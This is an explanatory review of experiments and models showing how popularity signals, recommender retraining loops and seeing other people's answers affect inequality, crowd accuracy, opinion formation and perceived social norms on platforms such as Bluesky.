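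Inequality and unpredictability were both higher in the worlds than in the independent group. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give more of the numbers:

| | Counts shown, random order | Counts shown, most popular first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
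| Gini coefficient across the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In the second experiment, the independent group's Gini coefficient was 0.19. Unpredictability was about 50 percent higher than in the first experiment, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06).

In the second experiment, sorting the list made popularity more obvious, but it also made popular songs easier to reach, and people mostly choose from what they see first. Some of the increase in inequality may therefore have come from position alone, as on Expedia, rather than from a wish to follow the crowd. The distinction matters little for a feed, because ranking by popularity always has both effects.

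Quality still affected a song's success. The researchers measured quality by a song's share in the independent group, though Salganik and Watts prefer the word "appeal", since a song that teenagers like is not necessarily good. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs were the least predictable when success was measured by market share. Songs' average ranks across the eight worlds were very similar in the two experiments, with a correlation of 0.93. The effect of quality is therefore clear when results are averaged over many worlds, but a real market produces only one result.

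A third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, suggests that luck matters less when people sample more songs. These participants listened to about seven songs each in the popularity-ranked worlds, twice as many as the teenagers. Inequality was about as high as before, but unpredictability seems to have been lower. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to go unnoticed because people listened so widely. This result is tentative because it comes from only two worlds. The popular songs also differed between the two audiences. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, was in the bottom half of the chart in six of the eight teenage worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with older participants.

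Download counts were useful to each participant because popular songs were better on average. But the more participants relied on the counts, the less the final counts reflected what people would have liked on their own. Salganik and Watts think the same is true of bestseller lists and music charts. The experiment left out marketing, reviews and conversations between friends, and the researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets.

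### One false upvote

A single vote can start the process on a live site. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested this on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups. They gave one false upvote to 4,049 comments and one false downvote to 1,942, according to Wikipedia's article *Social influence bias*, and left the rest alone. Random assignment was necessary because, as Aral explained to MIT News, a high score can come from either a comment's quality or a few lucky early votes that snowballed.

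The first person to see a falsely upvoted comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it. If 5 percent of first readers would normally have upvoted it, the false vote raised this to 6.6 percent. The effect accumulated, and these comments' final ratings were 25 percent higher on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. Readers seem to have been more willing to upvote a comment that looked underrated than to downvote one that looked overrated. On a site that ranks by votes, mistakenly high ratings would therefore tend to last longer than mistakenly low ones.

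### Which party holds which opinion

The same process can determine what each political party stands for. For *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues ran two experiments with 4,581 people, using separate worlds as in the music market. Participants said whether they agreed with each of 20 statements. Those in eight worlds could see how the two parties in their world were leaning, while those in two control worlds could not.

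Republicans and Democrats disagreed much more in the worlds where they could see each other's leanings. But Republicans in one world adopted positions that Democrats adopted in another, which suggests that the disagreements did not reflect deep differences in values. Larger divisions were also less predictable. A few early answers could link a statement to a party, and supporters of that party who answered later took the same position.

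The experiment can't show that long-standing disagreements, such as the one over abortion, began this way. It is more informative about new questions, where supporters don't yet have a party line to follow. That fits the 2023 experiment on X, where ranking changed opinions on current events but not partisanship.

### When a worse option can stay ahead

Popularity doesn't always preserve a bad start. In several experiments, groups that began by favouring a worse option drifted back to the better one, while in others they got stuck. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, offer an explanation for choices between two options. It depends on two quantities:

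- d is the gap between the options when they are equally popular. If 55 percent of people then choose the better song and 45 percent the worse one, d is 0.10.
- M is how much a person's chance of choosing an option jumps when it goes from just behind to just ahead. The authors call this the marginal majority effect.

They prove that the worse option can stay ahead permanently if M is greater than d. Suppose listeners notice only which song is ahead, and the worse song attracts 35 percent of them when it is behind and 55 percent when it is ahead, so M is 0.20. Once the worse song takes the lead, it wins most new listeners and its lead tends to grow. If the songs start level, the worse one ends up permanently ahead about 24 percent of the time. If taking the lead instead raises its share of new listeners only from 42 to 48 percent, M is 0.06. The worse song then loses most new listeners even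 when it is ahead, and the better song always wins in the end.

The proof shows only that lock-in is possible when the jump is large enough. Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed three experiments with separate worlds, including the one on political statements, to see whether smaller jumps prevent lock-in. Groups got stuck on the less appealing option when M was greater than d, and rarely otherwise.

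Software that emphasises popularity ranks can create the jump even without a psychological cause. In a list sorted by downloads, one extra download can move a song from second place to first, where many more people see it. A site could reduce this effect by randomly ordering items with nearly equal counts.

### Choice, retraining and new recommendations

The music market ranked songs by a simple count that was the same for everyone in a world. Modern recommenders make a separate prediction for each person, but they also learn from past choices. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which users' choices become training data, the company retrains the recommender on that data, and the new recommendations influence the next round of choices.

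On a music service, the loop can favour hits. A song that many people have played appears in many listening histories, so the software can connect it to many kinds of listener and recommend it widely. The software then uses the extra plays in its next round of training. A song that the software never recommends gets few plays, and the data can't be used to tell whether people dislike it or haven't heard it.

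Such loops can form wherever software helps create the data it uses. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing in which software sent officers to the districts with the most recorded crime. The officers found more crime there because they were looking there, so the software sent them back. The simulated records drifted from the historical pattern of crime, much as the two-song model can turn equal songs into a hit and a flop. The proposed remedy was to lower a district's chance of receiving more officers as the crimes they discovered there were added to the data.

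Researchers have little direct evidence about this loop on real platforms. Public datasets usually record what people chose but not what the software recommended to them, and companies rarely reveal how often they retrain it. Most studies of the loop are therefore simulations.

### More variety for each person, less overall

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of the loop for eight recommenders, starting from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Each month they retrained the recommender on the simulated choices. They also varied the adoption rate, which is the share of choices that simulated users made from the recommender's list of 20 items. The users made their other choices from a mixture of generally popular items, their own past favourites and a few unfamiliar items.

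At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations usually spread their choices more evenly over the items they consumed. This effect was strong on Last.fm and mild on Amazon. But total demand on Amazon became more concentrated. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of sales across products was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. Concentration changed much less on Last.fm.

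Each person's choices can become more varied while the group's choices become less varied, as happened with the four imaginary readers who all ended up buying the same two books. A small example shows what retraining can do next. Ana likes a jazz band, Ben a folk singer and Cleo a metal band. Each plays six songs a week, and all three occasionally play the same pop hit.

| | Each person's plays (favourite, hit) | Everyone's plays (jazz, folk, metal, hit) | Gini, each person | Gini, everyone |
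|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 5, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 3 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Recommender suggests the hit | 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After retraining on those plays | 1, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 15 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

In the second row, all three listeners have a more balanced week than before, but the hit's share of all plays has risen from 17 to 50 percent. The recommender has added variety to each person's listening by recommending the same hit to everyone. After retraining, the hit crowds out the favourites, and both kinds of variety fall.

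Barlacchi and colleagues also found that individual variety fell month after month at every fixed adoption rate, and they call the apparent gain from recommendations illusory. People who used recommendations more started with more variety, but it still declined. Variety also fell when nobody used recommendations, so the simulation doesn't show that recommenders cause the decline. The simulated users drew 80 percent of their own options from popular items and past favourites, so they would tend to repeat their choices anyway. The measure may also exaggerate the decline. A new customer who has bought five things once each has a Gini coefficient of 0, which can only rise when they buy some of them again.

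The findings on total demand are more useful because they differ so much between recommenders. The three that concentrated Amazon sales the most had also recommended the smallest shares of the catalogue in an initial test. SpectralCF recommended only 1.7 percent of the products, or about 25 of 1,448. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a person has already bought, covered 61 percent and also led some buyers to niche products. The most accurate recommender on Amazon covered 71 percent of the catalogue, so accuracy didn't require concentrating sales. A company could check a recommender's coverage before releasing it.

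Real platforms may behave differently. On Spotify, podcast recommendations reduced the variety of what each person streamed, so recommendations do not always increase individual variety, even at first.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The experiment provides rare evidence on what happens after people respond to a change in recommendations. To reduce late-night use, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10 percent of users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

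The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. About 18 percent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. During the campaign, the group with the boost used the app 14.75 percent more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 percent more overall. For someone who spends the typical 1.8 hours a day on the app, the overall increase is a little over two minutes a day.

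The extra use outlasted the boost. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks before the difference faded, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week. The two groups behaved alike among people who never opened the app at night, as expected, since the boost could not reach them.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned from the campaign. Before it, the recommender may have underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, and because it rarely showed them any, it collected little data that could correct the error. The campaign made it show them one, some people watched, and later training used their reactions. After the boost, games, anime and sport made up a larger share of feeds, while books, cars and news made up a smaller one. Categories that had appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds gained the most.

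Another possibility is that the reminders worked as advertisements and made people more interested in celebrities or the app. The researchers tested this by looking at how often people watched the videos they were shown. This rate rose in almost every category, but not clearly more in those related to celebrities, so greater interest in celebrities seems unlikely to be the main cause. Use of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, didn't change.

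The increase in use is well established, but the explanation is less certain because the researchers couldn't see inside the recommender. Celebrity videos gained only 1.5 percent in share during the campaign, less than half the gain for games. The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. If the recommender trains on everyone's data, some of what it learned would also affect the control group's recommendations, which would make the measured effect too small.

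A one-week test would have shown that the reminders failed, but not that some of the effect would continue for two months. If the explanation is right, a recommender can also learn from any temporary promotion, whatever the promotion's purpose. Luo and colleagues point out that companies could deliberately use such campaigns to find out what else people will watch, which would probably increase the use that the reminders were meant to reduce.

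### Testing the loop on live feeds

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build and run their own feeds. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) examines 64,853 sets of posts with identical text that appeared at about the same time, across 250 of these feeds. In a third of the sets, a feed showed one copy and left out another. Authors whose posts a feed had never shown before had a reciprocal rank (1 divided by a post's position) that was lower by 0.061, roughly the difference between fifth and seventh place.

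This looks like cumulative advantage, because past exposure predicts future exposure even when the wording is the same. But the audit didn't assign exposure at random, and a familiar author may also have more followers or a better reputation. To separate luck from these differences, researchers need several versions of the same feed.

*A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (2026), a trial that Devin Gaffney and colleagues registered in April, applies the music market's design to Graze Trending News, a live Bluesky feed. They planned to assign about 9,000 users to nine worlds from 23 June to 23 September, with three worlds for each of three ranking rules. One is the feed's existing rule, which is based on reactions within each world. The other two rank posts by reactions per view, so a post can rise without first collecting many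 reactions.

Rates based on a few views are unreliable, so both rules smooth them, one lightly and one heavily. Suppose the average post gets 2 likes per 100 views, and a new post has one view and one like. Its raw rate is 100 percent. Adding 10 imaginary views at the average rate lowers it to 11 percent, and adding 1,000 lowers it to 2.1 percent. Light smoothing lets an unknown post rise quickly, perhaps by luck, while heavy smoothing keeps its rate near the average until it has many more views.

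The researchers expect that rules that spread attention more evenly may also make it harder to predict which posts succeed. They will measure both for each hour's new posts, about 170 on average, and compare them with a separate estimate of quality based on reactions in a chronological feed. The worlds are less separate than those in the music market, because participants can still see what is popular on the rest of Bluesky. As of October 2026, the registry listed the trial as in development, with no results and a planned end date of March 2027.

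## When seeing others' answers makes a crowd more or less accurate

When a question has a correct answer, such as how many calories are in a meal or what oil will cost in three weeks, researchers can measure collective accuracy, which is how close a group's combined answer comes to the truth. They can also test whether people become more or less accurate as a group when they see each other's answers, as they do in a feed. This isn't possible for matters of taste, such as whether a song deserved to be a hit, because they have no correct answer.

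### Why averaging works

In 1944 a researcher named Klugman asked soldiers to predict when the Second World War would reach an armistice. The average of their answers was closer than 85 percent of the individual ones, as Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, recounts. Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on three quantities:

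- σ is the typical size of one person's error.
- n is the number of people.
- ρ is the correlation between two people's errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake.

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The typical error of the average is the square root of this. Take 100 people with σ = 10:

- If ρ = 0, the typical error is √(100 × 0.01) = 1.
- If ρ = 0.2, it is √(100 × 0.208), or about 4.6.

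With ρ at 0.2, the hundred people do no better than five independent ones. Adding more people barely helps, since the average of a million would still be off by about 4.5. The formula also assumes that people don't err in one direction on average. If most people underestimate a distance, their average will be too low, however many of them there are.

Errors become correlated when people rely on the same source. If a fifth of the variance in their errors comes from one misleading article that everybody has read, the correlation ρ is 0.2. Exchanging answers can also correlate errors, but without making the average less accurate. Suppose 100 people with unrelated errors see the group's average, and all adopt it. Their errors are now identical, so ρ is 1, but the typical size of each person's error, σ, has fallen from 10 to 1, and the average is still off by about 1. Seeing other people's answers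 therefore doesn't have to make the average less accurate, but it does if it gives too much weight to the wrong people.

### What happened when people saw each other's guesses

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12 and answered each question five times in a row. They earned money for answers close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with each other. Each group answered two questions without seeing others' answers, two after seeing the group's average from the previous round, and two after seeing everyone's answers.

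When students could see others' answers, their own became much more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers. An official consulting such a group would see near agreement and might not realise that the right answer lay outside it.

The experiment looks less discouraging for the individual students. For any set of guesses, with errors squared:

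group error = average individual error − diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the guesses. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 130. Their average is 110, so the group error is 10² = 100. The squared individual errors are 100 and 900, which average 500, and the diversity is 400. If both people then settle on 110, diversity falls to 0 and the group error stays at 100, but the average individual error falls to 100. So if diversity shrinks and the group gets no worse, its members must have become more accurate on average. Becker notes that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this, and argues that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's accuracy.

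Becker ran a larger experiment with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar. Most participants joined networks of 40, which were either decentralised, with everyone having the same number of connections, or centralised, with one randomly chosen person having far more than anyone else. Participants guessed, saw the average guess of the people they were connected to, and revised their answers twice. A control group could revise its answers but saw nobody else's.

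| Group | Change in the error of the group's average |
|---|---|
| Decentralised network | −10% |
| Centralised, central person's guess pulled towards the truth | −43% |
| Centralised, central person's guess pulled away from the truth | +19% |
| Control | No significant change |

The decentralised networks improved because people whose first guesses were good revised them less, which gave them more influence on the group's final answer. If everyone had given equal weight to their neighbours, they would have converged on the average of the first guesses, and the group would have been exactly as accurate as before. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 104 and 130, which average 117. If the first moves a quarter of the way towards the second, and the second moves three-quarters of the way towards the first, they meet at 110.5. The groups with the strongest link between accuracy and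 stubbornness improved the most.

This gain may not be reliable. In a second experiment, on financial forecasts, Becker found that individuals improved but the group average did not. In *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions*, Adjodah, Leng and colleagues (2021) collected forecasts of share, oil and gold prices from 2,037 finance professionals, before and after showing them other people's forecasts and the asset's recent prices. Sets of forecasts that were more accurate on average were also less consistent from one round to the next, and the balance between accuracy and consistency depended on how much the forecasters had relied on each other. Relying on others improved accuracy in the round that ended on the day of the Brexit vote, but that was only one of seven rounds. Participants also chose which information to use, so those who followed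 the crowd may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Seeing others' answers improves individuals' accuracy more reliably than it improves the accuracy of the group's average. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers. Answers became more alike in 90 percent of the trials. People who revised their guesses were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's average got worse. The exception was centralised networks whose average got worse, where the chances were about even. The people who were usually most accurate also tended to benefit.

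Whether individual or group accuracy matters more depends on the decision. Someone choosing how much to save for retirement needs a good estimate of their own, and seeing other people's estimates will probably help. An investor who treats a market price as a forecast relies on the group's accuracy, which may have fallen even though each member learned something from the others.

### Skewed guesses and influential people

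The Zurich students' guesses were badly skewed. When people don't know a quantity's order of magnitude, most guess low and a few guess far too high, since a guess can be a thousand times too large but can't fall below zero. The students' average first guess for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 inhabitants per square kilometre, while the median was 130 and the true figure was 184. Such skew is common. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, first guesses on about 27 of 32 questions were consistent with a log-normal distribution, a standard skewed curve.

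Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, used skew to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. They reanalysed four of them, including the Zurich experiment and Becker's first, with 2,885 people in 99 groups. In their model, one person, picked at random, has extra influence:

group estimate = ω × (one influential person's guess) + (1 − ω) × (average of all guesses)

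If ω is 0, everyone counts equally, and if it is 1, the influential person decides alone. The table uses ω = 1/3 and a true value of 100. Five people make the same guesses in both columns, except that the last person guesses 140 in one and 1,140 in the other.

| Who is influential | Group estimate, even guesses (average 100) | Group estimate, skewed guesses (average 300) |
|---|---|---|
| The person who guessed 60 | 87 | 220 |
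| The person who guessed 80 | 93 | 227 |
| The person who guessed 100 | 100 | 233 |
| The person who guessed 120 | 107 | 240 |
| The last person (140 or 1,140) | 113 | 580 |

When guesses are spread evenly around the truth, the plain average is already right, so giving one person extra influence can only make it worse. In the skewed set, one wild answer pulls the average up to 300, and giving extra weight to any of the other four people moves it back towards the truth. Concentrated influence therefore helps in four cases out of five.

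In the fifth case, though, the group does much worse. Across all five cases, its average distance from the truth is 200, the same as for the plain average. Almaatouq and colleagues measure how often a group comes closer to the truth, and they acknowledge that other measures of error can favour a different structure. Skew also doesn't always favour concentrated influence. If people tend to guess too low and their guesses aren't widely spread, the few high guesses pull the average towards the truth, and an influential person, who probably guessed low, pulls it back down.

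For guesses that are unbiased and independent, the cost of concentrated influence has a familiar form:

variance of the group estimate = σ²[ω² + (1 − ω²)/n]

This is the earlier formula with ω² in place of ρ. An ω of about 0.45 reduces the accuracy of a crowd of 100 as much as a correlation of 0.2 does, and again a larger crowd hardly helps. Jackson and Golub (2020), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, prove a general version for people who repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. A large society converges on the truth only if its most influential member's influence shrinks to zero as the society grows.

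Almaatouq and colleagues tested their explanation by checking whether a skewed or a symmetrical curve better fitted the first guesses on each question. Groups that had interacted made smaller errors than groups that had not on questions where the skewed curve fitted better, which was most of them, and larger errors where the symmetrical curve fitted better. A simulation in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had led to a similar conclusion, that a crowd's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence helps.

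The pattern is good evidence that the shape of the distribution of guesses matters, but weaker evidence about ω, because the team didn't measure anyone's influence. They assumed that any interaction concentrates influence, since some people are more talkative, persuasive or stubborn, so they counted even Becker's decentralised networks as centralised. Skewed groups might also have improved because the people with the most extreme guesses saw how far they were from the others and corrected themselves. Pilgrim and Becker, who used much of the same data, say they couldn't measure how much influence each person had.

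Someone who can collect all the guesses can deal with skew by taking the median, without needing an influential person. In the skewed example, the median is 100, the correct answer. The students' median guess for Switzerland's population density was also far more accurate than their average. But nobody collects independent guesses from a feed's users before they read each other's posts.

### What a feed does to ρ and ω

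A feed that shows everyone the same popular posts probably raises ρ, the correlation between users' errors, because many people then pick up any mistake in those posts. This is an inference from the mathematics. The Zurich experiment measured how far answers converged in groups of 12, not how correlated users' errors are on a live platform.

Personalisation could have the opposite effect. Suppose that all 100 people in the first example see the same misleading source, which produces a ρ of 0.4. The typical error of their average is then about 6.4. If half of them instead see a different source, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, the error falls to about 4.5. So a feed that sends people to different sources can make the crowd's average more accurate, even if every source is misleading. The benefit disappears if the sources share their mistakes, as they might if many of them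 draw on answers from the same AI model.

The evidence on ω is somewhat better, because researchers have measured the first step towards it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) randomly varied the position of the same posts on a trending feed seen by 585 people, and found that a post's rank affected how people engaged with it. Together with cumulative advantage, this means a few authors can reach a very large audience partly by luck. X's penalty for several posts by one author in the same feed doesn't prevent this.

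The remaining step is an inference. A high ω requires readers to change their own estimates, and people often look at a post without believing it. In the political experiments on Facebook and X, large changes in what people saw often had little or no effect on what they thought.

The model of Almaatouq and colleagues may also make feeds look better than they are, because it picks the influential person at random, while an engagement ranker does not. If a wild guess draws more replies than a sensible one, the person who guessed 1,140 is the most likely to end up at the centre, and if they do, the group estimate becomes 580. The skew in the guesses would then make this leader especially harmful, although it makes a randomly chosen one useful. A ranking that favoured people with good track records would be more like the cases in Becker's centralised networks where the central person pulled the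 group towards the truth.

### Opinions that have no right answer

People also influence each other on questions with no correct answer, such as how much to tax inheritance. Researchers can still study where opinions end up and whose opinions count most. The standard starting point is a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In it, each person's opinion is a number, which they repeatedly replace with a weighted average of their own opinion and other people's. The weights stay fixed.

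Suppose opinions run from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). Dana weights her own opinion at 0.8 and the opinion of each of her two followers at 0.1. Each follower weights their own opinion at 0.6 and Dana's at 0.4.

| Round | Dana | Each follower |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| In the long run | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The group starts with an average opinion of 0.1 but settles at 0.5 because Dana ends up with two-thirds of the influence, which corresponds to an ω of 0.5. Her influence comes from having an audience that gives her opinion more weight than she gives theirs.

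The model predicts that people who are all connected, even indirectly, will eventually agree, but real groups often don't. In the experiment by Macy and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats moved apart when they could see each other's leanings. One reason may be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour views close to one's own.

Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, add a recommender and confirmation bias to repeated averaging. In each round, a person's new opinion combines the average of their neighbours' opinions with a response to a recommended opinion:

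response = u × e^(−α(u − x)²)

Here u is the recommended opinion, x is the person's current opinion, and α is how sharply they reject views unlike their own. If u equals x, the response is x. The further apart u and x are, the closer the response gets to 0.

The recommender's goal is for everyone to reach an opinion of 1. Suppose it broadcasts the same recommendation to everyone in every round, α is 4, and the members of a community all start with the same opinion.

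| Recommended opinion | Where the community starts | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Anywhere | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | Above about 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | Below about 0.55 | About 0.05 |

A community that starts at 0.6 responds to a recommendation of 0.9 with 0.63, so its opinion rises a little, which makes the next recommendation more acceptable. A community that starts at 0.4 responds with 0.33, so its opinion falls, and the next recommendation seems even more extreme. Two communities with fairly similar opinions can therefore see identical feeds and end up far apart. A milder recommendation would have raised the second community's opinion to 0.5. With α at 4, this split appears when the recommended opinion is above about 0.78.

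The lower resting point depends on the formula's questionable assumption that someone who rejects a recommendation drifts towards 0, the neutral opinion. If rejection left the person's opinion unchanged, a community that started in agreement would move towards the recommended opinion from any starting point, however slowly, and the lower resting point would disappear. The model fits a person who loses interest in a cause after hearing it overstated better than one who ignores the message.

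Grünter and colleagues also work out the best personalised policy. The recommender shows each person an opinion somewhat closer to the target than their own, and updates it as their opinion changes. With α at 4, someone at 0 would see 0.35 and someone at 0.4 would see 0.61. In the model, this brings everyone to the target from any starting point. If the designers don't know how easily people reject unfamiliar views, they can assume the worst case and take smaller steps, which still brings people to the target but takes longer.

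This would be a powerful tool for persuasion, for good or bad purposes, but the researchers have tested it only in simulations. Escalation made no difference to opinions in Liu and colleagues' video experiment, but that experiment used one short, fixed sequence. The policy in the model instead adjusts to each person for as long as needed.

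## How beliefs about other people drive joint action

A feed can change what people do without changing what they want. A worker who favours a strike may stay at her desk until she believes that enough colleagues will walk out. A customer who trusts his bank may still empty his account if he hears that others are emptying theirs. Both act on a belief about other people, and feeds are one place where people form such beliefs.

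A perceived norm is what a person believes others do or approve of. Some of the clearest evidence that perceived norms affect behaviour comes from an experiment that did not involve social media. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be free to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men agreed. The researchers told a random half of them the true figure, then let every man choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the informed men, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives.

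### How a few accounts distort the picture

*Inside the Funhouse Mirror Factory* (Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel, 2024) compares social media to a fairground mirror that enlarges some features and shrinks others. It cites estimates that 10 percent of American Twitter users write about 97 percent of political tweets, and that the 3 percent of accounts that are toxic produce a third of all content. *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (University of Bath, 2026) likewise reports that 10 percent of users produce over 90 percent of political content, and warns that political parties may adjust their policies to views that only seem popular.

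In a hypothetical network of 100 members, 97 post one polite message a day and the other three post 16 hostile messages each. Those three people write 48 of the 145 daily posts, or 33 percent. A reader who sees every post in chronological order and judges the members by the posts would think that a third of the members are hostile. If engagement ranking then shows each hostile post twice as often as each polite one, the hostile share of the feed rises to about 50 percent. Switching to a chronological feed would remove the distortion caused by ranking but not the distortion caused by how often people post. A rule like X's discount on an author's second and third posts in a batch counteracts both.

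Reposts can also make a claim seem to have more independent support than it does. *The voice of few, the opinions of many* (2022) classified 14 percent of the Twitter users who spread false stories about Covid-19 as creating content and 86 percent as only repeating it. Someone who sees a claim from ten accounts may count ten independent opinions even if nine of the accounts only reposted what the tenth wrote.

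*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (2025), by Lee, Neumann and colleagues, found that Americans estimated, on average, that 43 percent of Reddit's users had posted severely toxic comments. The true figure was about 3 percent. According to Nautilus' *We overestimate the prevalence of online trolls*, participants who received accurate data felt more positive, were less likely to see their fellow citizens as being in moral decline, and recognised more often that most people don't want harmful posts to go viral.

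Readers also misjudge individual posts. Brady, the psychologist who studied outrage and likes, contacted Twitter users soon after they posted to ask how outraged they were, then asked other people to judge the users' outrage from the same posts. These observers saw more outrage than the users reported, especially observers who used social media a lot to follow politics. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the group's outrage too, and to see hostile communication as more normal.

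### Three feeds on Bluesky

These studies show that people hold distorted beliefs, but not whether a feed's ranking causes them. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. *Nature* had reviewed and accepted the plan before the experiment began, so the researchers couldn't quietly drop predictions that failed.

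One feed was chronological. Another ranked posts by engagement, taking the network's most popular recent posts and choosing those most similar to what the user had liked before. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", started from the engagement feed and re-ranked political and social posts. It moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down. It also moved down posts by anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the most active 1 percent of users.

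Participants had to log in twice a day, react to or write at least three posts a week, and answer a weekly survey. The researchers also sampled about 100,000 public posts a day to estimate what people on Bluesky were really posting. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of posts were political and 6 percent were toxic.

The table sets the main predictions about the engagement feed, compared with the chronological one, against the results.

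| Prediction for the engagement feed | Result |
|---|---|
| It shows more moralised, emotional and toxic posts | Broadly confirmed, with larger effects after the election |
| Users overestimate political and toxic posts by more | The opposite before the election, by 3 to 4 points; no clear difference after it |
| Users think others are more tolerant of toxic posts | The opposite, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale |
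| Users see more hostility between the parties | Confirmed, especially after the election |
| Users react more to moralised and toxic posts | Mostly not confirmed |

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* puts the increase in exposure to moral outrage and political content at about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Kellogg Insight gives 57.3 percent for political posts alone after the election, so the 80 percent figure probably refers to outrage. Much of the toxic material came from outside users' networks, where 15.8 percent of posts were toxic at the peak, compared with 10.0 percent of posts from inside.

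The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic, moralised, negative and political posts compared with the engagement feed. It evened out users' voices, but its scoring rule also explicitly penalised toxic political posts, so Brady's description of it as not judging content is incomplete. One of the journal's reviewers made a similar point in the published peer review, and the team replied that a post can be moral or emotional without being toxic, such as an apology or a call to action. The drop in moralised posts is therefore a finding, whereas the drop in toxicity mostly confirms that the software worked.

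The same feed was supposed to favour constructive posts, but it showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed. Engagement ranking promotes outrage, and about a tenth of the posts that the software labelled constructive also expressed outrage, as when someone argues carefully for a policy and then condemns its opponents. The most active posters wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts on average than everyone else, so reducing their reach removed some of both.

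### What the users believed

Before the election, people on the chronological feed overestimated the share of political posts on Bluesky by about 37 percentage points and the share of toxic posts by about 33. They apparently thought that about 60 percent of posts were political and almost 40 percent were toxic. Their feed wasn't ranked and closely matched the network's true mix, so ranking can't be the main cause of their errors. Some of the gap may come from the measurement, because a classifier that labels too few posts toxic makes everyone's guesses look too high. People may also carry over expectations from other platforms.

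The engagement feed made these guesses slightly more accurate before the election, even though it contained more political and toxic posts. The diversified feed didn't make them more accurate than the engagement feed did, and the amount of moralised content it removed from a person's feed made no difference. That amount varied by only about 2.5 percentage points between people, so a larger change could still have an effect.

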